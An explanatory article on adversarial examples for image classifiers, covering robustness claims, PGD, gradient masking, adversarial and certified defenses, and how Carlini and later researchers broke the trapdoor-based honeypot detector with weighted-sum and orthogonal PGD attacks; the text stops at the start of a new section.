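# What a Broken Adversarial-Example Defense Shows: New Attacks and Reapplied Known Ones

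## What does it mean to claim robustness, and to break the claim?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model errs on it. The standard case is an image classifier, which assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "truck". The classifier mislabels a photograph it previously labelled correctly after changes to the pixels that a person would not notice. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks with altered inputs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

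A defense is a method meant to make a classifier resist such inputs. Researchers have proposed many, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that most were broken soon after publication. Attackers often needed only gradient descent, the standard optimization method in machine learning, applied to a well-chosen quantity. In 2020 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini argued that published defenses should at least require attackers to develop something new, because researchers learn little from a break by plain gradient descent except that one idea failed. Whether that standard is fair depends on what a break establishes, which in turn depends on what the defense's designers claim.

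### The terms of a claim

Let x be the original image, y its correct class and f the classifier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to x and for which f(x′) ≠ y. The attacker wants one particular wrong class in a targeted attack and any wrong class in an untargeted one.

Researchers usually measure how close x′ is to x with a norm, which gives the size of the change x′ − x. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, where a coordinate is one colour value of one pixel. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual L∞ limit is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range, but all 3,072 values may change at once. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change,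 and a limit on it permits a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. A change within such a limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation.

Real attackers have no reason to respect these limits, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. They defend keeping the limits because they are exact, and argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

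The limit is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Most published defenses use a white-box threat model, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for every input can count as such a secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

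An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If designers claim robustness to changes of L2 length up to 1.5, an attacker who fools the classifier with some other kind of change has learned something useful about it but has not broken the defense. A break is an attack within the claimed threat model that reduces robustness well below the claimed level.

Defense papers normally state the claim as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. When the limit on changes is zero, this is the same as ordinary accuracy, which the literature calls clean accuracy. Random testing is a poor substitute for this worst-case measure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure,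 whereas an attacker would deliberately search for one.

### How an attacker searches

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the classifier errs. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise a loss. The function that the attacker optimizes is the attack loss, L(x, y), and the most common choice to begin with is the cross-entropy loss familiar from training. The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ limit it repeats one update:

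xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

- The gradient ∇L(xᵢ, y) lists, for every coordinate of the current image, how steeply the loss rises when that coordinate increases.
- The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus. Under an L∞ limit every coordinate has its own allowance, so the steepest permitted move changes each by the full step.
- The step size α sets how far each coordinate moves in one round.
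- Proj, the projection, returns the image to the allowed set. Here it clips any coordinate that has strayed more than 8/255 from its original value.

The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the allowed set and may take a thousand steps. The procedure is called descent even though it raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. It is old and simple, but Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, needed no other method to mislead commercial vision-language models.

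An example worked by hand shows why PGD works. Suppose a classifier computes a linear score from three coordinates with weights (2, −1, 3) and answers "cat" when the score is positive and "truck" when it is negative. A cat picture scores 0.5, and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first and third coordinates and raises the second, each by the full 0.1. The score falls by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6 to −0.1, so the answer becomes "truck". No permitted change lowers the score more, because the largest possible drop in a linear score is the limit times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 6. One step of PGD from the original point, with α = 0.1, makes exactly this change.

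That sum grows with the number of coordinates, so changes too small to see can be enough. If a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image had 3,072 weights with an average absolute size of 0.01, an attacker who could change each coordinate by up to 8/255 could move the score by about 0.96.

Deep networks are not linear, so their gradient changes from point to point and PGD takes many small steps instead of one large one. The search can stall at an image that is worse for the network than its neighbours but not the worst in the allowed set. Unlike with the linear score, the attacker therefore can't be sure that no better attack exists.

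### What an attack proves

Suppose PGD reduces a classifier's accuracy from 95 to 60 percent. For each newly misclassified image, PGD has produced an altered copy, and anyone can check that the copy stays within the allowed limit and gets a wrong label. The true robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 60 percent. It may well be lower, because PGD may have missed adversarial examples near the images still classified correctly. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

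An attack that fails on every input proves nothing about robustness, since the upper bound it gives on robust accuracy is just the clean accuracy. Attacks often fail for mundane reasons, such as running for too few steps. Carlini and colleagues report that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that took a million. They call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works but can run only finitely many. Evaluators therefore build adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defense being tested. For the same model and perturbation limit, a later attack can lower a published robust accuracy but cannot properly raise it.

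Results from several attacks should therefore be combined image by image. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, and attack A fools it on 40 of them and attack B on 20 others. An attacker can run both on every image and keep whichever result works, which fools the classifier on 60 images. The upper bound on accuracy under attack is then 40 percent, lower than the 60 percent under A alone or the 80 percent under B alone. To compute it, the evaluator scores each image under each attack (1 if the label stays correct, 0 if not), takes the minimum over attacks for each image, and then averages over images, instead of averaging for each attack and picking the smallest average. AutoAttack, the customary benchmark attack, combines four methods because one may succeed where another fails.

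### Scoring a detector

Some defenses try to reject altered images instead of labeling them correctly. These detection defenses compute a suspicion score for every input and reject those that score above a threshold. An attacker must then obtain a wrong label while keeping the score under the threshold.

At any given threshold, the detector has a true positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and a false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs it rejects by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. A true positive rate therefore means little by itself, because a detector that rejects everything scores 100 percent. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the trade-off between the two rates across all thresholds.

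The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. Suppose two adversarial images score 0.2 and 0.4 and two ordinary photographs score 0.3 and 0.6. Only one of the four possible pairs (0.4 against 0.3) is in the right order, so the AUC is 0.25. This is worse than guessing, because the attacker's images tend to score as less suspicious than ordinary photographs, and at some thresholds the detector rejects a larger share of ordinary inputs than of adversarial ones. Reversing the detector's verdicts would not help against a white-box attacker, who would know of the reversal and optimize against the reversed score. The AUC also averages over thresholds nobody would use, so an operator who can tolerate rejecting 5 percent of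 ordinary pictures needs to know the true positive rate at that setting.

### Gradient masking

When an attack fails on a classifier that isn't robust, the most common reason is gradient masking, also known as obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients no longer lead to them. Suppose the designer of the three-coordinate classifier adds a step that rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before computing the score, and that the rounded cat picture scores 0.5. A minute change to a coordinate usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction in which to move. A shift of 0.1 still moves each rounded value by exactly 0.1, so the same change as before takes the score from 0.5 to −0.1, but an evaluator who relied on PGD alone would report perfect robustness. The attacker can get around the rounding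 by including it when computing the score and leaving it out when computing the gradient. This is an instance of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique that Tramèr and colleagues describe. Added randomness or saturated activation functions can also mask gradients.

### Adversarial training

Among defenses without a proof, adversarial training has held up best. It builds the attack into the training of the classifier. Where ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

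minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

In practice, each round of training runs PGD against the current weights to find a damaging version of each training image, then updates the weights to lower the loss on those versions. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that the loss being minimized is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, because PGD may miss the most damaging version. The resulting classifier therefore has no robustness guarantee, and attacks give only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

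Adversarial training still has a better record than other defenses. Brau and colleagues say that input transformations, denoising steps and detectors have repeatedly proved less robust under attacks that were stronger "or merely better-tuned". Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses that add a new component to adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains modest. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 models that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44 percent. The best model reaches 75.28 percent, with a clean accuracy of 93.6 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues gave 74 percent as the state of the art, citing a different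 model that was trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Robust accuracy would plateau at about 90 percent under the scaling law that the model's developers fitted, and reaching that level would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense supplies a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label of a given image. The linear classifier shows the idea at its simplest. Its score was 0.5 and its absolute weights sum to 6, so no change of less than 0.5/6, about 0.083 per coordinate, can turn the score negative, whatever method the attacker uses. The share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that carry a proof at the chosen limit is the certified accuracy. It bounds robust accuracy from below:

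certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack

Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of obtaining such proofs for deep networks. One uses verification programs, which express the network and the limit as a system of constraints and solve it. The exact problem is NP-complete for common networks, and solving it takes too much computation for networks of any interesting size. Another, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the majority vote. It works with any underlying classifier, but the guarantee holds only with a certain probability and each answer requires many evaluations.

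The remaining approach builds the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. This constant, K, is the largest factor by which a change in the input can change the output. For L2 changes, the label is then safe within a radius of

(highest class score − second-highest class score) / (√2 · K)

and a single evaluation of the network yields the proof. Without a known K the gap between the scores says little. In one example of theirs an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, and the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with K = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

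The best certified models still have a worse balance of clean accuracy and robustness than adversarially trained ones, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Verifiers cannot certify adversarially trained networks in reasonable time, so the two bounds stay far apart for these networks. Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained certified models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but only for L2 limits.

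*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 44.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.75. This figure is not comparable to the 75 percent above because the two limits allow different changes. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well outside the certified radius, while an L2 change of 0.75 could fall entirely on one colour value and far exceed 8/255.

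A certificate proves only that a label is stable, and a stable label can still be wrong. The proof also concerns an idealized network, while the certifier is software that can have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one certifier's reference code that found exploitable errors. In a demonstration, the program certified 98.42 percent of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius within which adversarial examples existed.

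## What happened when the honeypot defense was broken?

Carlini's argument about novelty comes from a short paper in which he broke a detection defense proposed in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020). Stronger attacks had defeated every earlier attempt to remove or hide a classifier's weaknesses, so Shan and colleagues proposed adding a weakness instead. If the designer plants an easy way to fool the classifier, and attackers' search procedures lead to it, the designer knows what the resulting images look like inside the network and can reject them. Computer security has long used such decoys, called honeypots. Shan and colleagues call the planted weaknesses trapdoors. CCS, a leading computer security conference, accepted their paper for November 2020, and Carlini broke the defense before the conference took place.

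### How a trapdoor catches an attacker

A trapdoor is a fixed pattern that the classifier learns to associate with one class. To protect all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Shan and colleagues made one pattern per class. Each pattern had five squares of 3 × 3 pixels, scattered over the image and filled with random intensities. They blended the pattern into the image with a weight of 0.1, so a colour value of 100 under a pattern value of 250 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 250 = 115.

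The technique comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone who can tamper with the training data teaches a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. Here the model's owner does the same thing on purpose. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ · ℓ(y_t, f(x + Δ))

The first term is the usual training term, which rewards predicting the correct label y for the image x. The second rewards predicting the trapdoor's class y_t whenever the image carries the trapdoor Δ, and λ sets the balance between them. In the experiments, the models assigned at least 97 percent of images with a trapdoor to the trapdoor's class. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.3 to 86.9 percent on CIFAR-10.

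The owner then records a signature for each trapdoor. Just before its output, the network represents an image x as a long vector of neuron activations, h(x). The signature φ is the average of h(x + Δ) over many images that carry the trapdoor. When a new image arrives, the detector measures how closely its activations point in the direction of the signature, using the cosine similarity:

cos(h(x), φ) = h(x) · φ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖φ‖)

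The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, if h(x) = (3, 4) and φ = (1, 0), it is 3/5 = 0.6. The detector rejects any image whose similarity exceeds a threshold. If the owner accepts a false positive rate of 5 percent, they set the threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary images fall below it.

An attacker who wants the label y_t runs gradient descent on the loss for that class. Training on trapdoored images should create a large dip in this loss, and the search should converge there. Shan and colleagues support this with two theorems showing that, under their assumptions, an altered image whose activations closely resemble those of a trapdoored image will very probably receive the trapdoor's label. An attacker who follows the trapdoor therefore succeeds. But the defense needs the converse, that any attacker who succeeds must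 have followed the trapdoor, because the detector misses adversarial examples with unrelated activations. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this and rely instead on experiments with existing attacks.

Newer detectors still rely on the same kind of inference. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much a change to an image grows from one layer of a network to the next. At least one layer amplified the change beyond the range seen with harmless transformations in 87.5 percent of the attacked images they examined, compared with 3.6 percent of harmlessly transformed images. The 87.5 percent figure describes existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about the test can look for adversarial examples that avoid this amplification, so Yun and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks.

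### The evidence before the break

Shan and colleagues tested the honeypot defense on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and photographs of 1,283 people's faces. They used six standard attacks, PGD, BPDA and four others:

- FGSM takes a single gradient step.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- ElasticNet does the same with a different measure of size.
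- SPSA does without gradients and estimates slopes from small random changes.

With trapdoors for every class and a false positive rate of 5 percent, the detector caught at least 94 percent of the adversarial images in each of the 24 combinations of attack and dataset. On CIFAR-10, it caught all the adversarial images made with PGD and averaged 97 percent over the six attacks, compared with 78 to 93 percent for three earlier detectors.

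None of these six attacks took the detector into account. Shan and colleagues therefore also considered attackers who know about the trapdoors, up to an "oracle" who knows their exact shape, position and signature. In most of the countermeasures they describe, the attacker tries to get rid of the trapdoors by pruning neurons, training a substitute model on the classifier's answers, making the network unlearn the trapdoors, or obtaining the original, trapdoor-free network. All of these failed. Adversarial examples computed on the network that had unlearned its trapdoors fooled the deployed network at most 6.7 percent of the time, and those computed on the original network at most 3 percent.

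These results concern attackers who craft images on a different network and hope the images transfer. A white-box attacker can instead run gradient descent on the deployed classifier and its detector together. The designers had also tried this, without success. They reported that the detector kept an AUC of 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack, even when the attacker could make changes 6.3 times as large as the stated limit.

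### Carlini's two attacks

The designers gave Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, early access to their code. He kept to their L∞ limit of 8/255 and began with the most common attack on detectors, a weighted sum. Over all permitted changes δ, it maximizes

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · cos(h(x + δ), φ)

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, and the second is the detector's suspicion score. λ is the weight the attacker gives to evading the detector. Carlini tuned λ by hand and found that 5 was too small, 10 was too large, and 8 worked. After 100 steps of gradient descent, the detector's AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

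Carlini had used this form of loss against earlier detectors, and the designers had used it in their own evaluation. He writes that he cannot explain why it worked for him and not for them. One possible explanation is that the range of usable weights is narrow, so an evaluator who tried only 5 and 10 might have rated the defense much more highly.

The sensitivity to λ is also a defect of the attack. A successful adversarial image has to stay within the limit, receive a wrong label and escape the detector. Projection guarantees the limit, but the weighted sum guarantees neither the wrong label nor the escape. If λ is too small, the search goes on raising the classifier's loss on an image that the classifier already mislabels while the detector still flags it. If λ is too large, the search makes an image ever less suspicious although its label is still correct. Carlini's second attack therefore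 checks the image before each step and works on whatever is still missing:

- While the label is still correct, the step raises the cross-entropy loss.
- Once the label is wrong, the step lowers the similarity to the signature.

The two kinds of step often point in opposite directions, so that each undoes the progress of the one before. To prevent this, Carlini removed from the cross-entropy step the part that would make the image more detectable. Let g_x be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and g_d the gradient of the similarity. The standard way to remove from g_x its component along g_d is

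g_x − ((g_x · g_d) / ‖g_d‖²) · g_d

Suppose an image has only two coordinates, with g_x = (2, 1) and g_d = (1, 0). Raising either coordinate brings the classifier closer to an error, but raising the first also increases the similarity, which makes the image more suspicious. The product g_x · g_d is 2 and the squared norm of g_d is 1, so the orthogonal step is (2, 1) − 2 · (1, 0) = (0, 1), which changes only the second coordinate. For a small step size η, the full step (2, 1) would raise the classifier's loss by about 5η and the similarity by about 2η. The orthogonal step raises the loss by only about η, but it doesn't raise the similarity, so the attacker has no increase to reverse later.

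The formula printed in Carlini's paper divides by ‖g_d‖ ‖g_x‖ instead of the standard ‖g_d‖². In the example this gives (2, 1) − (2/√5) · (1, 0), or about (1.11, 1), which still makes the image more suspicious. The two formulas agree only when the gradients have the same length or are perpendicular, so anyone who reimplements the attack should use the standard one. The error is no reason to doubt the break, because anyone can check directly whether an adversarial example succeeds, however the attacker found it.

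The improved attack reduced the AUC to 0.02. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, the detector caught none of the adversarial images. Carlini notes that with enough steps the alternating attack would work equally well without the projection, which only makes the search more efficient.

The designers had also claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the network but not the signature φ. Carlini showed that such an attacker can estimate φ by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the activations of the resulting adversarial examples. The defense steers ordinary adversarial examples towards the signature, so their average lies close to it. He then reran the attack that uses φ with the estimate in its place, and the defense failed again.

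Carlini also argues more generally that if an attacker can find, for each image, two adversarial examples whose activation vectors are perpendicular, and submits one of them at random, the detector can never catch more than half. This is a little too strong, because a signature halfway between two perpendicular vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each. A detector with a lower threshold could therefore catch both, though it might also reject many ordinary images.

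### Two and a half hours of work

Carlini recorded the whole session, from opening the code to the final result, and published it with spoken commentary as *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (2020). His timestamps show how he spent the time.

| Minute | Work | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the code and builds tools for the attack | |
| 26 | Writes plain PGD against the classifier alone | |
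| 44 | Confirms that his results match the designers' | |
| 59 | Starts on a stronger loss | |
| 72 | First break | 0.40 |
| 74 | Starts on the alternating attack | |
| 116 | Alternating attack works | 0.25 |
| 125 | Adjusts parameters and lets the attack run longer | |
| 142 | Final attack | 0.017 |

The first break took 13 minutes once he had a working baseline and had begun on the stronger loss. The AUC at that point was 0.40, slightly different from the 0.46 in his paper. The alternating attack then lowered it to 0.25, and parameter changes and longer runs lowered it further, so the final figure reflects a good deal of tuning as well as the new update rule.

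Carlini thinks that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break published defenses. He writes that it is often "a purely mechanical process without much deep thought required", and two and a half hours was a typical time for him. But he was an unusually practised attacker, who had broken ten detectors with David Wagner in 2017 and had just helped to break a further series of defenses with Tramèr. A break can be hard for others even when its components are known. The designers knew their system far better than he did and had tried the same loss function, yet they had concluded that the defense held.

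### Routine or custom-tailored?

Carlini calls his attacks simple modifications of well-known methods. He writes that "we should hope that attacks on published defenses require novel attack approaches". In his view, a defense that falls only to a sophisticated attack can still be extremely valuable, because it helps researchers separate the fundamental properties of adversarial examples from the accidental ones. When plain gradient descent is enough to break a defense, he sees "few generalizable lessons" beyond the failure of one idea.

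The designers described the same events differently. Carlini had offered to test the defense after the conference accepted it, and Shan and colleagues added a section on the outcome to their final version. They describe his work as two advanced attacks, "custom-tailored to target trapdoors", and say the attacks succeeded because of this tailoring. They also stress that the attacks took far more computing power than researchers normally use, and give 10,000 steps of optimization as an example. Carlini's paper mentions 100 steps for the weighted sum that first pushed the detector below chance.

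Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge the attack by its components, which makes it look routine, or as a whole, which makes it look tailored. Gradient descent, the cross-entropy loss and the weighted sum were all old, but the suspicion score in the sum, the weight of 8 and the trick for estimating the signature were specific to this detector.

Shan and colleagues concede that both attacks "effectively break" the basic defense. In their own tests on MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time. They then tried two amendments. In the first, the detector compares only a random sample of neurons with the signature, and the owner can change the sample at any time. Using 5 percent of the neurons reduced the attacker's success rate to 40 percent. The second amendment, planting several trapdoors for each class, helped only slightly by itself. Together,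 the two amendments reduced the success rate to below 40 percent against an attacker who had to estimate the signatures.

They call these results preliminary and say they ran out of time. An attack that succeeds two times in five still seriously weakens a detector that caught at least 94 percent of adversarial images in the original tests. The attacks had also been designed for the version without random selection. An attacker who knew about the selection could optimize against many random subsets of neurons at once. Carlini did not test the amendments and left their robustness as an open question. Shan and colleagues took the episode as a reason for defense papers to include more rigorous attacks of this targeted kind.

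### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021), four Berkeley researchers and Carlini turned the second attack of 2020 into a general method and used it on the amended honeypot defense.

Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers. The earliest attacks on classifiers looked for the smallest change that causes an error, which is difficult because the set of images that a network mislabels has a complicated shape. Researchers made the problem manageable by swapping the goal and the constraint, so that the attacker limits the size of the change and makes the error as severe as possible within that limit. A detector adds a second complicated condition, and only one of the two can become the goal. Evaluators therefore went back to a weighted sum of the classifier's loss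 and the detector's score. The right weight is unknown in advance and may change during the search.

A badly chosen weight leads to what Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. The attacker can change the input only by a limited amount, and the search uses too much of it on one condition while the other remains unmet. Suppose, as a simplification, that the limit is 10 units, that causing a wrong label takes 6 and that evading the detector takes 4. A search that uses 7 units on the detector has only 3 left for the classifier and fails, even though a split of 6 and 4 would have succeeded.

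Their remedy has two forms. Selective PGD takes a step on the classifier's loss when the image lacks the label the attacker wants, and on the detector's score when it has that label, so it never works on a condition that already holds. Orthogonal PGD does the same but projects each step so that it does not disturb the other condition. Carlini's 2020 attack projected only the steps against the classifier, while Orthogonal PGD also projects the steps against the detector. Either version changes only a few lines of an ordinary PGD program.

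The team then attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken, the honeypot defense with random neuron selection among them:

- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier to recognize adversarial images by the activations they cause in the first.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's answer with that of a second network, which sees the image after a mathematical transformation. Its designers expected the two answers to diverge on adversarial images.
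- The SPAM detector borrows from the detection of hidden messages in pictures and looks for disturbed statistical relations between neighbouring pixels.

The attacker in these tests had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced the chosen label and evaded a detector set to a 5 percent false positive rate. The smaller limit, 0.01, is about 2.5/255.

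| Detector | Designers' figure | Orthogonal, limit 0.01 | Selective, limit 0.01 | Orthogonal, limit 8/255 | Selective, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot with random neurons | 2 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 37.4 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 100 | 100 |
| SPAM | 3 | 98.8 | not run | 100 | not run |

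Random neuron selection had therefore added almost no protection against an attack that did not waste its budget. Bryniarski and colleagues had converted the honeypot model from one software library to another, which could have introduced errors. So they sent their adversarial images to the designers, who confirmed that the images evaded the detector.

The paper is inconsistent about how often the attack on the honeypot defense succeeds when the detector rejects half of all ordinary pictures. The success rate is above 99.9 percent in the text, but the table of results lists 93 percent at the smaller limit and 92 percent at 8/255. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of 7 and 8 percent for the defense under the same conditions, which fits the table. This is hardly independent confirmation, since its numbers for this defense are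 exactly 100 percent minus the 2021 figures. The inconsistency makes little practical difference, because no operator would accept a detector that rejects half of its legitimate inputs, and the text and the table agree when it rejects 5 percent.

At the stricter setting of 50 percent false positives and the smaller limit, the projection raised success against the honeypot defense from 50.5 to 93 percent, but it did not help everywhere. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the usual 5 percent, the simpler selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one. The SPAM result is narrower than the others. The designers' program was hard to reuse, so Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network. They defeated the approach of recognizing attacks by these pixel statistics, but they did not test the published system itself.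 They advise others not to apply their attack blindly, because a future defense may require a different way of avoiding waste.

Carlini described his break of the honeypot defense as a simple modification of well-known methods with few general lessons to offer. He was too modest about the general lessons, because by the next year a technique from the break had defeated three detectors that have nothing to do with trapdoors. Bryniarski and colleagues presented that work, which centers on the technique, in 2022 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

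Carlini had been writing about the fundamental properties of adversarial examples, though, and orthogonal PGD adds little to what is known about them. The knowledge that carried over was how to search when two conditions must hold at once. The honeypot defense had not forced anyone to learn this, because the old weighted sum had already pushed the detector below chance. Carlini built the alternating attack because he wanted a more complete break. The defense therefore fell short of the standard he proposed, even though breaking it produced something that other researchers could use.

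### Detectors trained against the attack

Defenders can use a known attack to train the next defense. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, tested their detector with a version of PGD that alternates between the classifier's loss and the detector's. After 20 steps of this attack, the detector recognized only 50.67 percent of the adversarial images. After five passes of training on freshly generated images of the same kind, it recognized 95.74 percent.

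Lapid and colleagues objected that this evaluation and several others had left out selective and orthogonal PGD, and they built their own method, RADAR, around these attacks. Their detector is a separate neural network that classifies images as ordinary or adversarial. After they first trained it on images made with plain PGD, it had a perfect AUC of 1.00 against that attack. Orthogonal PGD cut the AUC to an average of 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and to almost zero on street-view house numbers and a selection of 50 ImageNet classes.

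They then adversarially trained the detector against orthogonal PGD and left the classifier unchanged. After this training, the average AUC under orthogonal PGD was at least 0.98 on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 16/255, twice the usual one, the attack's success rate at a 5 percent false positive rate fell from 84 to 1 percent. Selective PGD, which they had not used in training, succeeded 2 percent of the time, but it closely resembles orthogonal PGD.

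The attacks generally succeeded less often when Lapid and colleagues allowed larger changes, which suggests that they missed some adversarial examples. At smaller limits, success reached as much as 17 percent for some detectors. A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so an attacker should never do worse with it. Lapid and colleagues interpret the trend as improved detection. They also interpret the leveling off of the attacker's loss after a few steps as robustness, but gradient masking can produce the same curve. The trained detectors do resist orthogonal PGD as Lapid and colleagues ran it, with 100 steps, each nearly half as large as the whole permitted change. An attack that took smaller steps, or did not use the whole permitted change, might do considerably better.

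## When is an attack new, rather than gradient descent on a different loss?

Carlini's break of the honeypot defense looks routine when judged part by part, but custom-tailored as a whole. Any attack on a classifier has six such parts: the threat model, the attack loss, a way to obtain gradients or a substitute for them, a search procedure such as PGD, a starting point, and the amount of compute for steps, restarts and random draws. When the target is a published defense, the designers' claim already fixes the threat model.

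Once an attack runs for long enough, the search procedure tends to matter less than the loss and the gradients. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tried three standard optimizers, and all three found adversarial examples of identical quality, though one was much faster. They ran up to 200,000 steps on a single image (10,000 for each of 20 settings), but 1,000 steps per setting usually came close to the best result. Tramèr and colleagues call the loss the "key component" of an adaptive attack.

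### A loss that works on overconfident models

The last step of a classifier converts raw class scores, known as logits, into probabilities. This step is the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. The cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is −log p_y. This loss rises at the rate pᵢ as the attacker raises the logit of a wrong class i, and at the rate 1 − p_y as the attacker lowers the logit of the correct class. Both rates are close to zero when the classifier is almost certain of the correct answer.

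Defensive distillation, a defense by Papernot and colleagues, produced this kind of certainty. During training it divided all logits by a constant T, the temperature, and the network learned to compensate by making its logits about T times larger. After training, the defense dropped the division, but the logits stayed large. Carlini and Wagner found that with T = 100, the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network.

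Suppose an ordinary network gives a picture the logits 10 for "cat" and 5 for "truck". The probability of "truck" is about 0.007, so the slope is small but usable. If both logits are 100 times larger, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the slope is also zero and PGD does not move.

Carlini and Wagner avoided the softmax and worked with the logits. To obtain a target class t, they minimized

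max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The difference inside the brackets, the margin, is how far the target class trails the strongest other class. In the example, the margin is 5 for the ordinary network and 500 for the overconfident one, and raising the "truck" logit by one reduces it by one in both cases. The constant κ sets how confident the error must be. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target class draws level, while with a larger κ it keeps falling until the target leads by κ.

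Earlier attacks had succeeded against distilled networks only 0.5 percent of the time. With the margin loss, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. Distillation did make the changes to the images larger, raising their average L2 length from 0.33 to 0.60 for random target classes on CIFAR-10.

### Gradients for steps that have none

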